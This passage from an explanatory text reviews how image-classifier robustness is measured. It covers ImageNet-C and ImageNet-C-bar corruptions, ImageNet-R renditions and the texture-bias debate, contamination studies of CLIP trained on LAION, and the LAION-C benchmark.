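Mintun and colleagues use the minimum because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in the training data, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between clean images.

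If resemblance explains part of the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-C-bar. They made 30 new corruptions, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise, and kept the ten that were least like ImageNet-C by a related measure of distance. They set the severities so that a network with only default augmentation would find the two sets about equally hard, and fixed the selection procedure before looking at results for other augmentations. These are their average error rates for ResNet-50:

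| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

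AugMix, which combines several simple alterations, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, are practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian loses almost all of it. DeepAugment makes its training images by passing photographs through image-processing networks with deliberately damaged weights. Together with AugMix it keeps a little over half of a much larger gain. (This network was trained by other researchers with different settings, so its comparison with the baseline is less exact.)

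The new set does not seem to be harder in general. Five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on it, and a small vision transformer did 3.4 points better. But resemblance between augmentations and corruptions can't be the whole explanation, because training on images repainted in the styles of artworks also lost part of its advantage, though those images look nothing like any of the corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar also has only ten corruptions, so its average is sensitive to which ones are included. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely below the baseline's 57.4%.

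Mintun and colleagues liken ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to a dataset with only 15 examples. Researchers who tune a method on these corruptions should keep other, dissimilar ones for the final test. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are a poor choice because they resemble the original 15.

### Files, preprocessing and severities

The released ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Researchers can avoid this by generating the corruptions in memory. People can hardly see the difference, but the compression can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on images with Gaussian noise and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 57% on corruptions made in memory and 10% on the released files. For one image, its prediction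 changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine". The accuracy of the ordinary version of the network fell much less, from 40.3% to 36.6% on Gaussian noise averaged over the severities.

Whether images are loaded from the JPEG files or corrupted in memory can change which method looks best, especially if one of the methods was trained on uncompressed noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich report results on the JPEG files, while Mintun and colleagues apply the corruptions in memory. Taori and colleagues treat the two versions as separate tests. A new method and its baseline need to be tested on the same version, and a paper should state which one it used.

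Preprocessing the images can also change the score. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried a method that evens out contrast within small regions of the image. After they trained ResNet-50 for five more epochs on images treated this way, its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5. A denoising filter raised mCE to 82.1. The filter was supposed to leave clean images almost unchanged, but it probably removed fine detail from images without noise, so the harm on the other corruptions outweighed any gain on noise. Testing only on noise might have made the filter look like an improvement.

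The scores also depend on which severities are included. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods that alter a network's internal representations of images, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. This is reasonable, but it would lower the CE of the invented model above from 82.0% to 78.0%, its relative CE from 114.9% to 109.5%, and its average gap from 40.8 to 34.5 points.

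The mCE gives all five severities equal weight, so the faintest fog counts as much as the thickest. The definition of corruption robustness instead weights corruptions by how often they occur in the world. For a particular application, one could estimate how often each kind of corruption occurs and weight the error rates to match.

### Comparing scores from different years

In Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison, a large ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest mCE, 44.5. The same design scored 66.7 without those augmentations, or 51.7 if it was first trained on about a billion Instagram images. These results are about five years old, so they may not be the current record. It is also doubtful whether such corruptions are still out of distribution for models trained on web-scale data, so other researchers later made a set called LAION-C.

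Recent papers also use "mCE" for scores that have the same form of calculation but can't be compared with ImageNet-C scores. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It reports an mCE of 62.9% for Qwen3-VL-30B on one set of questions, MMBench, averaged over 49 corruptions and with another model in place of AlexNet. On a second set, MMMU-Pro, the best score was 85.0%, from a model other than Qwen3-VL-30B. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* averages over 19 corruptions of small CIFAR images, and *From Code to Field* divides by the errors of a ResNet-101.

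A score is comparable with the original results only if it uses the 15 standard corruptions, all five severities, the released JPEG files and AlexNet's published errors. Even then, training on extra data or on similar distortions can account for much of the difference between two models.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural shifts?

ImageNet-C images are easy to make and control, but people mostly care about images that nobody has corrupted on purpose. Taori and colleagues examined whether models with unusually good results on corruptions also had effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning better accuracy than their ID accuracy predicts. The correlation between the two was only 0.24 on ImageNetV2, so results on corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation, and it was −0.01 on ObjectNet. It was higher for single video frames, at 0.61 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 on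 YTBB-Robust. Results on some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions did not produce substantial effective robustness to the shifts.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed that synthetic tests say little about natural ones. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes, which they called Real Blurry Images. They then compared errors on these photographs with errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs:

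| Network | Average error on synthetic blurs | Error on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| With speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| With DeepAugment + AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| With adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.87 across all ten networks. Larger models, extra training data, self-attention and varied augmentation all helped on both kinds of blur. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

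The gains on real blur are much smaller, though. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error by 20 points on the synthetic blurs and by 7 on the real ones. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a 95% interval of about ±3 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish between the networks with errors between 54% and 55%. The 7-point improvement and the 13-point increase in error from adversarial training are both too large to be sampling error.

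The two findings conflict less than the two papers suggest. Taori and colleagues correlated effective robustness, which removes the effect of ID accuracy, while Hendrycks and colleagues compared plain error rates, which include it. The papers also tested different shifts. ImageNetV2 has ordinary photographs that may be slightly harder to recognise, and there is no obvious reason why training with blur or noise should help with them. By contrast, real blurry photographs look like synthetically blurred ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that such resemblance could explain the disagreement, though they did not test this on real images. The explanation would also fit the higher correlations on video, if video frames tend to be more blurred or compressed than photographs.

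How far each result generalises is still disputed. Real Blurry Images supports using synthetic blur to predict performance on real blur, but it contains no real fog, snow or sensor noise, so it can't show that the other 11 corruptions are equally good substitutes for real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues' photographs of shopfronts show that improvement on ImageNet-C doesn't always carry over to other shifts. DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4, but when they trained networks on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones, the error was 59.1% with DeepAugment and 56.7% without it.

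## Measuring robustness to renditions with ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R, short for ImageNet-Renditions, tests whether a classifier can recognise objects in paintings, cartoons, embroidery, sculptures, toys and tattoos. People cope easily with this natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs, and that some other primates can recognise line drawings too.

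### Collecting the images

ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes. Most came from Flickr searches that combined a class name with a kind of rendition, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface to pick out the images that showed a rendition of the class. Graduate students then removed images with a wrong label or more than one correct label.

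ImageNet-R is out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet because ImageNet's makers told their annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", though the annotators did not follow this perfectly. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell natural images from renditions and ran it on ImageNet's training set. It labelled 1.18% of the images (about 15,000) as renditions, or 0.4% (about 5,000) with a much stricter threshold. Some classes have many more renditions than others. Hendrycks and colleagues give "triceratops" as an example of a class with many, and they left it out of ImageNet-R.

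The reverse problem also occurs, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R are natural. If the share were exactly 5% and ResNet-50 made its usual 7.9% error on those images, its 63.9% error on the whole set would imply a 66.8% error on the true renditions. The share depends partly on definition, though, because they count an image as natural if it keeps fine-grained texture. A photograph of a very realistic animal sculpture could therefore count as natural even though it is a rendition.

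The choice of classes limits what ImageNet-R can measure. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred classes with plenty of renditions, so "strawberry" was a better candidate than "radiator". They also wanted any misclassification to be glaring. Of the 200 classes, 112 are animals and the rest are mainly vehicles, instruments, tools and food. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise drawings of plain household or industrial objects, which few people draw for pleasure.

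The search terms also limit the styles covered, since they include "origami", "graffiti" and "video game" but not, for example, technical diagrams or road signs. The proportions of the styles depend on what Flickr users had uploaded and tagged, so an average over the set does not weight styles by how often a particular application would encounter them. The filtering also removed any rendition too abstract for the annotators to recognise, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves the hardest renditions untested.

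### The texture-bias hypothesis

According to the texture-bias hypothesis, networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by surface texture, such as fur or scales, whereas people rely mainly on shape. Geirhos and colleagues popularised it in 2019 with a test that sets the two cues against each other. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a bear's outline with the texture of a clock. If a model names the shape class $n_s$ times and the texture class $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

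$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, mostly chose the texture, while people mostly chose the shape.

Renditions are a natural way to test whether networks depend on texture. A plush lobster has roughly the outline of a lobster, but its surface is fabric. If networks depend on texture, they should do badly on such images, and training that disrupts texture should help. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) describes ImageNet-R as emphasising shape over texture. But renditions also differ from photographs in other ways. Cartoonists exaggerate proportions, line drawings have no colour, and toys appear against different backgrounds from real animals, so networks could fail on ImageNet-R for reasons other than texture.

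Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also criticise the evidence for the hypothesis. They point out that a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias (80%) as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. They also found that many of the images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. People agreed fairly well about the shapes (Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly about the textures (0.29). People may therefore have favoured shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

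In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time from images. They either smoothed away texture with a filter or destroyed shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after the smoothing and 83% after a shuffle of nine pieces, but only 28% after a shuffle of 36, compared with 76% for people. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning the outlines of parts.

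The comparison between 80% and 28% is not quite fair because, by Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture information, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. A stronger texture filter might have reduced accuracy more. Their result for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe is harder to dispute. That network kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, so the weakness depends heavily on how the network was trained.

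Either account would explain poor results on renditions, since a cartoon changes both the outline of an ear and its fur. ImageNet-R measures how much accuracy a network loses on renditions, but identifying the cue it missed requires other experiments.

### Results by training method

Hendrycks and colleagues compared several ways of improving a ResNet-50, along with a larger network of the same type:

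| Model | ID error, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points |
| With ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 points |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 points |
| With style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 points |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 points |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 points |
| With DeepAugment + AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 points |
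| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 points |

ImageNet-21K has about 14 million labelled images in roughly 21,000 classes, around ten times as much data as the usual training set. Pretraining on this larger and more varied set of photographs lowered the error on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys, by only 1.1 points. The ID error fell by 0.9 points, so the gap hardly changed.

Making the network larger helped more. ResNet-152 has 60 million parameters to ResNet-50's 25.5 million, and its error was 5.2 points lower. ResNeXt-101, with 88 million, had an error of 57.5%. But a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix did better than either, at 53.2%. The two augmentations lowered the error by 6.1 and 5.0 points respectively when used separately, and by 10.7 together, which suggests that they correct mostly different mistakes. ResNeXt-101 trained with both still misclassified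 47.9% of the renditions, compared with 6.1% of the photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues take these results as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, because varied augmentation often distorts texture and also improves accuracy on renditions. The support is indirect. Of the methods in the table, style transfer alters texture most directly, but its gain of 5.4 points is about the same as the gains from AugMix and from ResNet-152, which had no special augmentation. Style transfer also produces images that look like paintings, so some of its gain may come from training on images similar to those in the test set.

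*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that network designs with better ImageNet accuracy generally have less texture bias, while replacing convolution with self-attention makes little difference. This suggests a possible link between network size and texture bias, which would fit the ImageNet-R results, where larger networks did better and self-attention did not reduce the gap.

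### How the two augmentations work

AugMix applies random sequences of simple operations to a photograph and blends the results. The operations include shifting the image, posterising it (using fewer colour levels) and solarising it (inverting the brightest pixels). The network therefore trains on a slightly different version of each image every time, but the object remains recognisable.

DeepAugment makes stranger images, in these steps:

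1. Take a network that turns one image into another. Hendrycks and colleagues used EDSR, which enlarges images, and CAE, which compresses and reconstructs them.
2. Damage its weights at random, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs.
3. Pass a photograph through the damaged network, and distort the signals between its layers as well.
4. Save the output with the photograph's original label.
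5. Train the classifier on these outputs together with the clean photographs.

In the published pseudocode, the damage to the weights changes about once every 20 images, and the signal distortions change for every image. Each of the two networks produces a distorted copy of the whole training set, so the classifier trains on about three times as many images.

The networks need not have learned anything about images for this to work. In a variant called Noise2Net, Hendrycks and colleagues used small networks with random, untrained weights. Each of four blocks adds a distortion to the image:

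$$x \mapsto x + \varepsilon\, f(x)$$

where $f$ is the random network and $\varepsilon$, the strength, is a random number between 0.375 and 0.75. A ResNet-50 trained this way had an ImageNet-R error of 57.6%, practically the same as the 57.8% with EDSR and CAE. Using all three sources of distortion brought it down to 56.0%. The variety of the distortions seems to matter more than where they come from.

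### Adjusting for ID accuracy

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their testbed of 204 models and measured effective robustness ($\rho$), which is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy predicted by the trend among standard models. DeepAugment with AugMix had a $\rho$ of +10.2 points on ResNet-50 and +11.2 on ResNeXt-101. The first figure is close to the 10.7-point fall in error in the table because the ID error hardly changed. This is unusually good evidence for a training technique, since the combination raised both effective robustness and OOD accuracy on images that had not been artificially altered. However, the same models had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

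The highest $\rho$, +29.1 points, came from a model trained on extra data. However, several ResNets that were also trained on extra data, either the full ImageNet or the 100 million images of YFCC, had a $\rho$ near zero or below.

Adversarial training gave mixed results. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested lost 4.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet-R. But one model in the testbed that combined adversarial training with layers that filter noise out of the network's internal signals gained 5.7 points and had a $\rho$ of +22.7.

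Several differences could explain this. The two denoising networks in the testbed are larger than ResNet-50 and lost less ordinary accuracy, scoring 65.3% and 68.3% on ImageNet, compared with 53.8% for Hendrycks and colleagues' network. The denoising layers or the way the attacks were generated during training may also have helped. Neither result shows that adversarial training itself helps or harms recognition of renditions.

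The model with the highest $\rho$ is also not necessarily the most accurate. Among models without extra data, the most accurate on ImageNet-R scored 57.8%. It was trained with AdvProp, which adds adversarial examples to the ordinary training images. The model's $\rho$ was only +7.5, because it was already very accurate on photographs.

The testbed also provides evidence on whether artificial corruption tests predict results on natural shifts. Across all non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only weakly correlated with robustness to corruptions ($r = 0.35$) and to adversarial attacks ($r = 0.30$). Among models with neither extra data nor adversarial training, the correlation with corruption robustness was 0.76. Corruption tests may therefore be a reasonable guide for comparing data augmentations with each other, but a poor one for comparing an augmentation with extra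 data.

### ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-Sketch, the set of black-and-white drawings, covers all 1,000 classes, including the plain objects that ImageNet-R omits. It measures a narrower shift because it has only one broad style. A model that does well on toys and graffiti because it can use colour would not have that advantage on ImageNet-Sketch.

ResNet-50 is less accurate on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-R (24.1% against 36.1%), but the larger number of classes also makes the task harder.

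ImageNet-R also overlaps with ImageNet-Sketch. Hendrycks and colleagues included ImageNet-Sketch's drawings in ImageNet-R, after removing mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, whose images were wrong. With up to 50 drawings in each of the other 199 classes, as many as 9,950 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images could come from ImageNet-Sketch. Taori and colleagues found that models behaved similarly on the two sets, but this is not independent confirmation because the sets share so many images. A paper that reports gains on both should ideally also report results on ImageNet-R without these drawings.

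### The Instagram model

By far the best model in Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison was a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels, and then trained further on ImageNet. The pretraining cut its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2% and its gap from 51.3 to 20.1 points.

Instagram users post a lot of art, and Hendrycks and colleagues had no reason to think anyone had removed it from the training data. A picture of a cartoon lobster with the hashtag "lobster" closely resembles a labelled test example. Without seeing the training images, they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this model.

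They contrast this with ImageNet-21K, which hardly helped and whose makers had excluded renditions. The contrast suggests that the renditions made the difference, but it is not a controlled experiment, because the Instagram set was about 100 times larger, its labels were of a different kind, and the two tests used different networks. The YFCC models had little or no effective robustness, even though their training images came from Flickr, the main source of ImageNet-R, and were not limited to photographs. Evidently, a large uncurated collection does not provide effective robustness by itself.

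Taori and colleagues asked the makers of the Instagram set how many renditions it contained. While waiting for an answer, they described two extremes. If the set contained many renditions, the score measures how much a model gains from social media images that include renditions. If it contained almost none, the score measures how much robustness to renditions a model gains from other images.

A high score on ImageNet-R from a model trained only on photographs is evidence for the second kind of ability, because the model must have learned something from photographs of lobsters that also applies to plush lobsters. ImageNet does contain some renditions, but they make up about 1% of the training data and probably can't account for differences between models that all trained on it.

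A high ImageNet-R score shows that a model trained on web images can recognise renditions, which may be all that a user needs. It is much weaker evidence that the model could recognise images in a style it had never seen. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on web images with the renditions filtered out, accuracy on renditions fell sharply.

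## Checking that test data lies outside the training data

CLIP, OpenAI's family of image models, loses much less accuracy on drawings than classifiers trained on ImageNet do. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that one version scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. That is a drop of 21.1 points, compared with 52.0 for ResNet-50. The same version scores 69.2% on ImageNet-R, higher than on ImageNet, though ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. These results are evidence of OOD robustness only if CLIP has learned to recognise objects in styles it has never seen, but its training data may have contained many drawings and paintings.

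CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, so that each image's features end up close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. It classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a lobster", and choosing the class with the closest match. It therefore needs no training on ImageNet.

Fang and colleagues (2022) found that the training data mattered far more to CLIP's robustness than learning from captions did, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) report. Models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness whether they learned from captions, from class labels, or from images alone before fine-tuning. Dataset size and network design also made little difference. Fang and colleagues did not establish which property of the training data was responsible. Later work by Xue and colleagues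 (2024) suggests that rich captions do contribute somewhat to robustness.

### Duplicates and domain contamination

Suppose a test set contains a drawing of a lobster. If the same drawing is in the training data, the test item is duplicated. If the training data contain other drawings, whether of lobsters, crabs or teapots, there may be no duplicates, but there is domain contamination, because the model has trained on the kind of image that the test was meant to hold out.

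Near-copies of test images in the training data explain little of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched the roughly 400 million images of LAION-400M and found near-copies of 3.1% of the drawings, compared with 0.04% when they searched ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated drawings and 35% of the drawings least like anything in LAION. Even if removing the copies from LAION had made the model misclassify every duplicated drawing, its accuracy on the whole test set would have been only about 2 percentage points lower.

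About 2.7% of ImageNet's validation images have near-copies in its training set, which may slightly raise the ID accuracy of models trained on it.

### Removing the closest images

The 2023 study also tested whether close matches that were not duplicates could explain CLIP's results. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without most of its redundant images. Their aim was to make it no closer to the test images than ImageNet is:

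1. Add ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Measure the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors in a CLIP model. Identical images score 1.
3. For each test image $t$, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, and call its similarity $s(t)$.
4. Delete every training image whose similarity to $t$ is greater than $s(t)$.
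5. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the images that remain.

They did this for six test sets separately and then for all six together. Only ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R required the removal of millions of images:

| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
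| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Too close to any of the six | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on the drawings by 5.4 points. But the new CLIP model still scored 44.8%, while an ImageNet-trained model with 68.3% accuracy on photographs would be expected to score only about 14% on the drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's success, and that the scale and diversity of its data probably mattered more.

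They did not claim to have measured true OOD accuracy. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, their method removed very similar sketches of dogs from the training data, but it left sketches of other animals and objects. Removing every sketch would have required a classifier for sketches, and they did not see how to decide what counted as one, such as whether to include a photograph of a tattooed arm.

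### Removing the whole domain

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used texture to separate natural images from renditions. One of them labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine-grained texture generally counted as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixed or borderline cases (such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm) as ambiguous. The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and made them strict enough that 98% of the validation images assigned to a category belonged to it.

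The strict classifiers left 64% of LAION-200M unassigned, but they produced two fairly pure training sets. LAION-Natural has 57 million natural images and LAION-Rendition has 16 million renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned the test sets in the same way, which left 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images. They then trained the same CLIP design on different sets of 57 million images:

| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
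|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Each figure is an average over five natural test sets or seven rendition test sets. The two columns cover different classes, so the difference between them is not an OOD gap. Figures within a column can be compared fairly, and the model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the other models. The loss in accuracy was about as large with 57 million training images as with 4 million, so there was no sign that collecting more photographs would remove it.

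The comparison with the mixed set, in the second row, is the most informative. A random sample of LAION also differs from LAION-Natural in including many ambiguous images. The mixed set excludes those images, yet the model trained on it did just as well on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. Accuracy on natural images hardly changed, so the LAION-Natural model's lower accuracy on renditions does not reflect a generally worse model.

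One weakness is that Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the objects shown in the two collections. If lobsters are more common in LAION-Rendition, some of the gain on drawn lobsters could come from seeing more lobsters of any kind. But seeing more lobsters should also have helped with photographs of them, and average accuracy on photographs fell slightly.

They also trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with and without the images that their classifier did not label as natural. The two versions performed about equally well on renditions. ImageNet-R therefore remains a reasonable OOD test for models trained on ImageNet, even though about 1% of ImageNet's training images are renditions.

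### How both results can be true

The two studies seem to disagree because they removed different images. The strict 2024 classifiers found about 15.8 million renditions in LAION-200M. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also ran these classifiers on the most heavily pruned training set from 2023 and found that 6.4% of its images, or about 12 million, were renditions. The pruning had left three-quarters of the clear renditions in the training set.

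Twelve million images were probably enough. In the 2024 experiment, raising the number of renditions from 13 million to 16 million added only 1.3 points. The 2023 pruning lowered the score by more than that, presumably because it removed the images most useful for the test.

The 2023 study therefore shows that CLIP can recognise a drawing without having seen a very similar one, while the 2024 study shows that it does much worse if it has seen hardly any renditions. A plausible explanation is that the model learns from some objects how drawings differ from photographs, and applies this to objects it knows mainly from photographs. The mixing experiments fit this explanation, because models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. This generalisation is useful, but it still requires some drawings in the training data.

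The 2024 study doesn't rule out that CLIP can generalise to some extent, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, LAION-Natural models had about as much effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture, and renditions in the training data can't explain that robustness. But nobody removed photographs with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds, so domain contamination could still affect the ObjectNet result.

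Teterwak and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to DomainBed in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* In each DomainBed test, a model trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and is then tested on a kind left out of training. Most recent methods start from a network pretrained on web data, which may already include the kind left out. Teterwak and colleagues split the test images by how closely the pretrained network's features for each image matched its features for the correct label. Recent methods did well on images with a close match, but every method they tested did poorly on the rest.

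They argue that similar images in the pretraining data help only if the network has learned them well. The split helps show whether a training method adds anything to its starting network, but it is weaker evidence about what the pretraining data contained. CLIP classifies images by the same match between image and label that defines the split, so the poorly aligned part will include images that appeared many times in pretraining but that the network still matches poorly to their labels.

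### LAION-C

Filtering LAION and retraining CLIP is expensive. The alternative is to make test images that are unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, took this approach because blur, noise and JPEG damage, which ImageNet-C adds to photographs, are common on the web. They designed six artificial distortions, each at five intensities:

- **Mosaic:** other photographs of similar average colour replace the tiles of a grid.
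- **Glitched:** parts of the image move sideways and the colour channels separate.
- **Vertical Lines:** short line segments in the local average colour replace the image.
- **Geometric Shapes:** between 150 and 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures cover the image.
- **Stickers:** between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover the image.
- **Luminance Checkerboard:** alternate cells of a grid become brighter or darker.

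The underlying photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people could take the same test. There are 273 photographs per broad class and about 131,000 distorted images in total. They tested 58 vision models on these images, and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a smaller sample.

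Nineteen students took the test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They had practised on other distortions, and they earned a bonus for high accuracy.

| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
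| Vertical Lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| All six | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

Guessing would give about 6%. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall score in the published results. It did about as well as people on the first three distortions and much better on the last three. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming people.

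That conclusion depends on the test conditions. People had only a few seconds per image, whereas they had unlimited time in Shankar and colleagues' ImageNet comparison. Each participant also saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" on each was the best of six or seven. In the most heavily distorted images, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on what remains of the background, which would let them answer correctly without recognising the object.

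### Is LAION-C out of distribution?

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts, and easily found similar images. This is good evidence against ImageNet-C as an OOD test for models trained on LAION, but we learn little from it about LAION-C. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist online, and the code for the Glitched distortion was inspired by a public program for making glitch art. LAION-C's versions are more extreme, so they may still be new to a model, but searching LAION for mosaics and glitch art too would make the comparison fairer.

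The second argument is based on difficulty. Many models score well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C are lower and vary more. Li and colleagues reason that if models solve one test almost perfectly and do much worse on another, the harder test is probably more OOD. But they set LAION-C's difficulty themselves, by adjusting the highest intensities until either people or a standard vision transformer did no better than chance. Adding more ordinary blur could make images just as difficult to classify without introducing a new kind of distortion.

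The third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two collections of images. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is the best of the three arguments because it doesn't depend on whether any model gets the answers right.

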